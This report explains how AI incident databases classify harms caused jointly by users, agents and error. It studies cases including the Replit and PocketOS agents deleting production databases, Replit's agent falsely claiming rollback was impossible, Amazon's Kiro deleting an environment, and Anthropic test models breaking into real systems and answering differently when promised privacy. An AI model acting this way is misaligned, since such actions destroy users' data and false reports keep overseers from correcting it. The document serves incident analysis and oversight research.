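# How AI incident databases classify harms caused jointly by users, AI agents and error

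## What incident databases record, and why agents make causes hard to code

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm or nearly did. A typical record has a short account of the event, links to the news articles or official documents behind it, and labelled fields for details such as the date, the company that built the system, the type of harm and sometimes the cause. Filling in these fields is called coding. Editors code the records in some databases, and language models (the software behind chatbots) do so in others. Any count of incidents by cause therefore depends on how the coders classified them.

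AI incident databases are modeled on aviation's. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* says that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes part of aviation's safety record to a shared archive of accidents and near-accidents. The comparison makes AI incident databases look somewhat better than they are, because aviation investigators have flight logs and expert inquiries to work from, while people who code AI incidents rely mostly on press reports.

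Researchers also use incident records to find gaps in their safety tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 records with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. An attacker triggers every test case, but 92 of the records describe safety failures with no attacker. Lawmakers also have reason to want good records, because official reporting is patchy. In 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

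### Four public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it documents a new incident or adds to an existing one. In mid-November 2026 the newest entry on its home page was Incident 1828, which gives a rough idea of the database's size.

The contents of an incident database depend heavily on who edits it. On the AI Incident Database's leaderboard, the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has 902 new incidents and the next named contributor has 93, so one editor's interests can look like a trend. The database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the cluster came partly from a deliberate search of local news there. Eleven of the 148 went into a group for agents, cybersecurity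 and operational misuse, and that count may also reflect where editors looked.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that AIM takes articles from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 a day, and uses language models to pick out and label the relevant events. In early December 2026, AIM showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

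AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) is an independent public-interest initiative that runs a repository of the same name. Members of the public can propose entries through its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and AIAAIC reviews them against set criteria. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) write that the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024, supported by over 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports.

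The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incident reports from the AIID. The company Arcola AI runs them through a series of language-model steps that label each incident by risk, cause and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covered 1,600 incidents as of November 2026.

Adding these totals would count many events more than once. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) screened the OECD's reports for actual harm, merged records of the same event across the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM.

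### Incidents and hazards

The databases also define incidents differently. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to such an incident but caused no harm. The AIID counts near harm as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which would be a hazard under the OECD's definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that AIAAIC's definition also includes events that only potentially cause harm.

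*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 14,530 entries in AIM, the OECD's monitor, and 5,312 of them, more than a third, were hazards rather than incidents. The hazard category is broad. In December 2026, it included Elon Musk's warnings in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction. From here on, this report uses the OECD's definitions unless otherwise stated.

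None of the definitions requires the AI system to be the only cause. The guide by Atherton and McGregor gives editors a but-for test. They can include an event unless this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The system does not have to be the dominant cause. Atherton and McGregor add that developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users may all share responsibility.

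### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only after a person who could have caught the error acts on it. In the standard example, a chatbot invents a court ruling for a lawyer. The invention harms nobody while it sits in a private draft, and Atherton and McGregor advise editors to treat such a draft as a product error or an "issue", the AIID's word for a danger without a qualifying event. It becomes an incident when somebody files it in court or a client relies on it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell entered the database after reportedly filing an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated legal errors in April 2026. In other cases, such as conversations that feed a user's delusions, the exchange itself does the harm.

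An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or making purchases, towards a goal a user has set. Its autonomy level is how much it does between points of human involvement. An agent that works through the night unattended has a higher autonomy level than one that needs approval for every payment. Companies often use the word “agent”, so Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ignore branding and apply the AIID's “AI agent systems” label only where evidence shows that a system took consequential action in several steps through tools, permissions, delegated authority or external systems.

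*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

When a coding agent deletes a live database, as in the cases at Replit and PocketOS, the agent issues the command, but a person or company has supplied the access that makes the command work. Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. Both the human and the AI can therefore be causes of the same deletion.

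Chatbot incidents also involve both a person and an AI system, but the person acts last, so a coder can use a simple rule and record that a human acted on an AI system's output. With an agent, the person often acts first, sometimes weeks earlier, and may be asleep when the harm occurs. A coder can't determine whether the person's act or the agent's mattered more from who acted last.

### One event, three contributions

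Three kinds of contribution recur in agent incidents. User configuration is what the person or organisation deploying the agent set up, including permissions, credentials, instructions, approval steps and backups. An agent decision is a step the agent chose that nobody specifically ordered. A plain error is a mistake or unintended defect, such as a software bug, a wrong setting or a misread file. Each is a contributing factor, meaning a condition that helped cause the harm, whether or not anyone calls it the main cause. A harm is jointly caused when at least two of the three contributed to it.

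The categories can overlap. An accidental wrong setting is both part of the user configuration and an error, so coders need a rule for such cases before they start.

In an invented example, a bookkeeper gives an AI agent access to a small firm's bank accounts and, to save time, turns off human approval of each payment. A supplier sends a bill for €1,200.00. The scanning software misses the decimal point and passes the bill on as €120,000. The main account does not hold that much, so the agent, whose only instruction is to pay bills on time, moves money from the firm's tax reserve and pays. The firm then misses a tax deadline and owes a penalty.

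All three factors here pass the but-for test. If the approval step had been on, the bookkeeper would probably have stopped the payment. If the agent had left the tax reserve alone, the payment would have failed, and if the scan had been correct, the firm would have paid €1,200. The test is good for deciding whether a factor contributed, but it can't rank the three.

An incident record can hold only one value in a single-choice field but every value that applies in a multi-label field.

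| Field in the invented record | As a single-choice field | As a multi-label field |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Financial loss | Financial loss |
| Cause | Agent decision | User configuration; agent decision; plain error |

With three possible causes, a single-choice field allows three entries. A multi-label field that requires at least one cause allows seven: three single causes, three pairs, and all three together. Four of these seven describe jointly caused harm, which the single-choice field cannot record.

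It can also lead coders who agree on the facts to choose different labels. Two coders could read the bookkeeper's story the same way, but one could choose “agent decision” because the agent moved the money, while the other chose “user configuration” because the missing approval step came first. Researchers usually report inter-rater agreement, or how often independent coders give the same label, as kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A low kappa on a cause field can mean that the coders understood the event differently, or only that they chose different labels when more than one fit equally well.

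Single-choice fields still have advantages. Their totals add up to 100 per cent, they are easy to chart, and they make coders commit to one answer. With multi-label fields, one incident can appear under three causes, and a careless reader may take it for three incidents. A plain list of causes also does not distinguish trivial factors from decisive ones.

Existing databases allow several values in some fields and only one in others. In the MIT tracker, one incident can involve several of 13 types of harm, so the counts overlap, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* points out. The tracker is stricter about causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which language models had to select a single category within each classification, and suggests scoring the relevance of every category in future. The AIID's field for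 deployers, the people or organisations that put a system to use, accepts several names. *Whose Risks Count?* observes that in one incident the AIID lists the hackers who exploited a Meta AI system as deployers alongside Meta itself. The entry records both parties, but the shared label hides how different their roles were.

### Misuse or malfunction

Many discussions of AI risk sort causes using an older distinction between misuse and malfunction. Misuse means using an AI system to do harm or in a way its developer did not intend. Malfunction means the system fails to work as intended. Schemes differ on whether misuse requires a harmful purpose, which changes how some cases are classified. Atherton and McGregor require intent, so the bookkeeper's actions were not misuse by their definition. Under the broader definition, switching off the approval step could be misuse if the agent's developer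 had told customers to leave it on.

Malfunction is no easier to apply. The scanning software plainly malfunctioned, but the agent is harder to classify. It followed its instructions and paid the bill on time, but it used the tax reserve to do so, which no sensible employee would have done. Atherton and McGregor, who use the term "failure" instead of malfunction, include actions contrary to reasonable expectations. Their definition would cover the agent's use of the reserve, while one limited to technical defects would not. Atherton and McGregor also treat misuse, failure and security as aids to analysis that can overlap, so an editor who follows them need not pick one.

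Other coders have to pick a single cause, which can leave out useful information. In the invented bookkeeper case, a record that names only the agent's decision omits the approval step, the one thing the firm could have fixed that afternoon. Across a whole database, the loss depends on how often harms have joint causes. A single-choice field loses little information if few do, but if most agent incidents resemble the bookkeeper case, a chart of their causes will largely reflect the rules coders used to choose among joint causes.

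## Four agent incidents and what each party contributed

The facts of real incidents come from people and companies with something to lose, and sometimes from the agent itself, whereas every fact in the invented bookkeeper case was known. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to distinguish each party's contribution: a deleted database at Replit, another at PocketOS, an outage at Amazon, and a group of security tests in which Anthropic's models entered real computer systems.

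These cases also involve a fourth kind of contribution, third-party design. This is what an outside supplier built into a product or service that the user relied on, such as its default settings, the permissions it offers or the way its delete command works. Because configuration and error overlap, a setting counts as user configuration if somebody chose it, however unwisely, and as plain error if nobody meant to have it.

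A fact counts as documented if a technical record shows it or the party it embarrasses confirms it. Other claims rest on one party's word, and the weakest rest on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. A language model asked to explain an earlier action will produce a plausible answer from the conversation so far, but the answer may not describe what led to the action.

### Replit, July 2025

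Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's AI agent to build an app. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. On 18 July (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*), the agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the production database, which held live data. Fortune reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

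The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. A software team can normally enforce a freeze with a technical lock that blocks forbidden changes, but Lemkin found no such lock. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his complaint of 20 July that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and his report that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted the complaint.

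The agent then told him, falsely, that Replit could not roll back the database and that every version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and wrote on 19 July that it had worked. If he had taken the agent's word, he might have given up data he could still restore. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

In a post on 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and said this should never be possible (NDTV, 2025). He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. He also announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not act, and automatic separation of development and production databases.

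According to SaaStr, Replit apps previously used one database for both testing and live customer data, so an agent that experimented on the test data was also experimenting on the customers' data. Replit now gives every app separate test and production databases and prevents the agent from modifying the production one, which is good evidence of what had been missing. With that design, the same commands would have destroyed only test data, so the shared database was a but-for cause of the customer data loss.

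Lemkin's contribution is harder to establish. He let an agent work on an app that held live data and relied on written instructions to restrain it, but the platform gave him little else to rely on. The strength of those instructions is also uncertain. The Register quotes him as saying he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". The quote follows a complaint that the agent had put 4,000 fictional people in a database, so "this" may refer to making up data rather than deleting it.

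Why the agent ran the commands is unknown. In messages that Lemkin posted, the agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware reports that it also rated the damage 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked. These messages are poor evidence of the cause, because the agent had been wrong about the rollback and Lemkin had already told it that it had done something terrible. The empty queries might point to an ordinary bug, but in the press accounts they appear only in the agent's explanation.

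### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud host Railway. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send Railway a delete request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

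Railway confirms the request. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same command and explains that the system accepted it because the token was valid. Crane is the main source for the claim that nobody had asked for a deletion, though Abdelwahab accepts it.

The two men disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete storage, and that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers four levels of access, and that this token had the broadest. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Nobody at PocketOS seems to have wanted a token that could delete the company's data, so its breadth counts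 as an error that Railway's design encouraged. PocketOS also kept the token where the agent could find it, which was user configuration. Crane accepted that this was a mistake when he replied to a critic. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes his reply: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

Railway's delete command also made the error much more harmful. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent by software took effect at once. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer's post on Railway's forum, describes an earlier loss that involved no agent. On 13 April, the customer was trying to fix a conflict and deleted the wrong production volume through the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only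 the website. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to requests sent by software.

The loss looked permanent in first reports. Crane wrote that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, so the request had deleted both, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also held separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored, apparently in full. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database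 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which carries the same date, still lists all the backups as deleted.

Crane gives great weight to the agent's explanation, which he calls a confession. When he asked for it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of such details because they come partly from the chatbot.

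The guess is plausible, since the task was in staging and the agent deleted something in production. If true, it would be a plain error, but only the agent's later text supports it. The statement about rules is also less clear than it looks, because the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent itself extended the rule to databases. Crane adds that PocketOS had set its own safety rules and that Cursor advertises protection against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so Cursor's account is missing.

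PocketOS is the clearest of the four cases of joint causation. The agent needed the stored token to send a valid request, but the token would have stayed in its file if the agent had not decided to delete something. A 48-hour delay would have given Crane time to cancel. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists AI as the main cause in *Incident 1469*.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells and also uses itself. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system, and Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. Its four unnamed sources said that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

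In its public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfigured control was a role, a set of permissions attached to an account. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon described the event as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

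Amazon gave no duration in its rebuttal and neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The access error is documented because Amazon admits it, but the account of the agent's decision comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

Amazon also argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. That is a fair point about the permissions, which would have been dangerous for anyone to have, but it doesn't show whether the agent's choice contributed. An engineer with the same excess access might have repaired the system without deleting anything, in which case this outage would not have happened. Amazon's argument would be stronger if the company explained what Kiro did and why an engineer would probably have done the same.

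A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved had not required the usual approval from a second person.

Later writers have described that missing approval differently. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, wrote that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two humans, but that it had its operator's permissions and a human error had widened them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 agent incidents, write that the agent "bypassed the two-person sign-off". That would make the cause an agent decision, whereas in the Financial Times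 version the engineers left out a check, which is user configuration. The Financial Times version is safer to code because the newspaper had spoken to people with knowledge of the event and its report contains no sign that Kiro evaded anything.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The change fits the employees' account that a second approval was missing, although Amazon doesn't directly confirm that account.

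The number of outages is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported an earlier disruption that involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, and quoted Amazon as blaming user error "in both instances". Amazon then said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, though a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two AWS outages and calls the 13-hour one a malfunction, but notes Amazon's view that users were at fault.

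### Anthropic's security tests, January to September 2026

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models before release. In a typical test, known as a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which models reached the real internet and entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents comprised seven runs.

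An outside company, Irregular, had built all the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were within the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released products.

Anthropic at first blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the open connection, and Anthropic acknowledged that both could have caught it by checking the access routes beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) places the misconfiguration in the third-party environment. The open connection was therefore a plain error in a supplier's system that the deploying company also missed.

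In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The models had written that their surroundings were simulated, which seemed a reasonable conclusion from their prompts. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

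Experiments on one model, Claude Mythos 5, support the revision. Anthropic took the responses that computer systems had sent the model during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its written reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently once it was deep in the task.

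Anthropic also restarted the run from saved points with parts of the text changed. Extra hints that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention that they might be, but didn't significantly change what it did. It gave up its original route only when the text stated outright that the target was on the public internet. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40 per cent when the reminder had come three turns earlier.

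These reruns are the closest thing to a but-for test in any of the four cases. The results for the hints point to an agent decision, since the model carried on when it had reason to stop. The results for the reminder suggest that the prompts, which were user configuration, also mattered. They don't prove that one sentence at the start would have prevented the harm, because the effect faded within a few turns. The reruns also began partway through, so earlier bad behaviour in the text may have encouraged more. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

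The same misconfiguration led to different behaviour in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it in less depth.

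The investigation also gives a reason to distrust the explanations agents offer afterwards, because the model's answers depended partly on who it was told would read them. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time, or 27 per cent when promised that the answer would stay private. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them, but it no longer relies on them alone.

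Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people divide the blame. The September findings are more credible because they are less flattering to the company than the July ones. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. A separate case suggests that the misconfiguration can't explain everything. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

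### The contributions compared

The Replit incident fits the definition of jointly caused harm least well. Besides the agent's decision, the most important factor was the shared database, which was part of Replit's design rather than a setting Lemkin chose. A scheme that covers only the user, the agent and error would miss this factor. The Amazon incident has the opposite gap, with no outside supplier, because Amazon both built and operated Kiro.

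The brackets in the table show the strength of the evidence, and "agent" means the evidence is the agent's own later explanation. The Financial Times's unnamed sources count as one party.

| Case | User configuration | Agent decision | Plain error | Third-party design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Freeze given only as an instruction (one party) | Deleted live data (documented) despite the freeze (one party) | False statement about rollback (one party); empty queries (agent) | One database for testing and live data (documented) |
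| PocketOS | Production token kept on a work computer (documented) | Used the token to delete a volume (documented) without being asked (one party) | Token broader than intended (documented); guess that only staging was affected (agent) | Immediate deletion and unclear token choices at Railway (documented) |
| Kiro | No second approval required (one party) | Deleted and recreated the environment (one party) | Role with too much access (documented) | None |
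| Anthropic tests | No stated scope; safeguards off (documented) | Carried on despite signs that targets were real (documented); biased reasoning as the explanation (one party) | Internet access left open (documented) | Irregular's test environment, which contained the misconfiguration (documented) |

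## The AI Incident Database's main-cause fields

Editors at the AI Incident Database describe each incident and name the parties involved, but they don't classify its cause. Outside groups contribute taxonomies, or classification schemes, for that purpose. The database's *List of taxonomies* contains three, for which the contributors are responsible. Human coders applied two of them, CSET and GMF, to some of the older incidents. A language model applies the third, which comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published descriptions of AI risks. Only the MIT taxonomy appears on the Replit and PocketOS records, and its field for the main cause accepts a single answer.

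### From a report to an incident record

A record starts with a source, usually a news article. The person who submits it enters its web address, title, authors, date and full text, and marks it as evidence of an incident or an issue. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat the source as a report and the event as a separate, numbered incident, which can have many reports. If a second newspaper covers the same event, or a regulator later investigates it, editors add the new document to the existing incident.

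Editors can also class a new event as a variant of an earlier one if it involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS involved different agents, so neither is a variant of the other. Editors can also link similar incidents by hand, and they linked the Replit incident to one in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files. The AI Incident Database's PocketOS page has no such link. Software that compares wording suggests three incidents as similar to PocketOS: an unbalanced computer game, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and the 2016 hack of The DAO, a cryptocurrency fund.

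Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that many are hard to divide into distinct incidents. One popular system can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way, a problem they call multiplicity. Other events have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families faced false accusations of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

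These choices affect any count of causes. The AIID has four records for Anthropic's security tests, one for each incident the company disclosed. An unintended internet connection in a supplier's test environment contributed to all four, so that kind of error would be counted four times. Atherton and McGregor also let editors record a whole campaign as one incident, which would reduce the count to one.

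Once editors have settled the boundary, they write a title and a description of about 500 characters. The description should cover what happened, how the AI system was involved, who was harmed and any important response. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out their own interpretation of intent and use words such as "reportedly" for unconfirmed claims.

The AI Incident Database's descriptions are so short that they leave out some causes before anyone classifies the incident. The PocketOS description mentions that the agent used a broadly scoped token, but not who created the token or where PocketOS kept it. The Replit description includes the code freeze and the false statement about the rollback, but not that testing and live data shared a database.

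### The four role fields

Editors then fill in four fields, each of which can hold several names. The developer is whoever built, trained or supplied the AI technology. The deployer is whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in the event. The harmed party is whoever suffered or nearly suffered the damage, and the implicated systems are the products and other technology involved. Editors add general classes, such as "AI agent systems", so that users can find comparable incidents.

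The table lists the main names in the first three fields and omits most of the general classes. Anysphere makes Cursor.

| Incident | Developer | Deployer | Harmed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit | Replit | SaaStr, Jason Lemkin, users of the SaaStr database |
| PocketOS | Cursor, Anysphere, Anthropic | PocketOS, Jer Crane | PocketOS, its customers, car rental businesses |
| Anthropic's tests, three July records | Anthropic | Irregular, Anthropic | Unidentified companies |

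Lemkin and Crane each ran a company and used a coding agent on a system where it could reach live data. The database lists Crane as a deployer but not Lemkin, although Lemkin selected and used Replit's agent and so meets the definition. The Replit record may reflect older editing habits, since it also lists products, including the agent itself, as developers and deployers, and Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to correct that kind of entry.

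The coded fields list PocketOS as both deployer and harmed party. This is their only sign of the company's own part in the loss, and it's a weak one, because a company that had secured its production token would also be a deployer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party, so an overlap between the roles doesn't show what anyone did wrong.

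The PocketOS record lists Railway's storage volumes and software interface among the implicated systems, but it does not name the company in any of the fields for parties. The developer field is for makers of the AI technology, and Railway supplied ordinary cloud storage. None of the four roles therefore naturally covers third-party design, such as Railway's immediate delete command.

### Entity, Intent and Timing

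The MIT taxonomy has two parts. The causal taxonomy has three single-choice fields: Entity, Intent and Timing. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and their subdomains. The AI Incident Database publishes the following definitions on its page for the taxonomy.

The Entity field records the main cause of a risk. Its value is AI if the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content. It is Human if the risk comes from human actions, such as choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using it improperly. It is Other if the main cause is neither a human nor an AI system, or is ambiguous.

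A jointly caused harm can meet the first two definitions at once. At PocketOS, the agent decided to delete a volume, which is an action by the AI system. PocketOS had also left a production token where the agent could find it, and a coder could reasonably call that improper use. The word "main" requires the coder to rank the two causes, but the definition doesn't say how.

The Intent field is Intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, Unintentional if it was unexpected, and Other if the case is unclear. The definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. This matters little when a fraudster uses a chatbot, but it matters a lot when an agent acts alone. For example, the PocketOS agent meant to delete a volume, while Crane expected no deletion.

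Timing records whether a risk arises before or after deployment. A product counts as deployed once end users, and not only developers, are using it.

### A taxonomy built for documents

All three fields come from *The AI Risk Repository*, a project that classified written descriptions of risk. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and gave each risk they could code exactly one value per causal field. A typical entry is a phrase such as "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". Whoever wrote the phrase has already chosen what to emphasise, so the coder only has to record that choice.

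This origin explains why the Entity field covers the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk". For an incident, journalists are usually the ones who present the cause. All three reports attached to the PocketOS record have headlines that describe the deletion as the act of an AI, which one of them calls an "AI Coding Agent". A coder who applied the definition literally would choose AI because of the headlines alone, whatever an investigation might find.

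Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI is a simplification, because many risks come from the interaction between them. In the 2026 version in the journal *Patterns*, they define Other to include risks that arise "from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone". The PocketOS deletion fits that description well. The AIID's page has the narrower wording, which covers ambiguous cases but doesn't mention interaction.

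They also warn that many so-called AI risks require human action during design, development or governance. The remedy for an incident labeled "AI" may therefore lie outside the AI system. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions or a delayed delete command would have limited the damage without changing the model.

### What the counts show

In July 2026 the AIID's taxonomy page showed codes for 988 incidents. Incident numbers had reached about 1,600 by then, so the codes covered roughly three-fifths of the database.

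| Field | Value | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 70.7% |
| | Human | 281 | 28.4% |
| | Other | 8 | 0.8% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 56.7% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42.1% |
| | Other | 12 | 1.2% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97.0% |
| | Pre-deployment | 22 | 2.2% |
| | Other | 8 | 0.8% |

The only Entity value meant for ambiguous causes covers 8 of 988 records, or 0.8 per cent. Slattery and colleagues put 21 per cent of their coded risks under Other. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their source documents may not name a cause, while a news story about an incident usually names somebody. Even so, eight records is very few for a database whose editors accept that developers, deployers and users may share responsibility. The instruction to name a main cause probably explains much of the low count.

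The AI label probably also covers incidents in which people deliberately used AI to cause harm. Of the 416 intentional incidents, at least 127 must have AI as their main cause, because only 289 incidents in the database are attributed to Human or Other. Few of these 127 can be cases of an AI system planning harm on its own, since most of the 988 incidents predate capable agents. More likely, people used AI to make deepfakes or run scams, and the classifier gave more weight to the harmful content than to the person who requested it. The 70.7 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of incidents in which an AI system acted on its own.

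Other pages that use the same taxonomy give different figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that 51 per cent of incidents were intentional. It also puts 426 incidents, or 35 per cent, in the domain for malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,217. If that total included the AIID's 988 incidents, coded the same way, about 205 of the other 229 (nine in ten) would have to be intentional. Malicious actors account for only 57 per cent of the tracker's 2025 incidents, so new cases of fraud are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of the same events probably have different codes on the two pages.

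### Two deletions with identical codes

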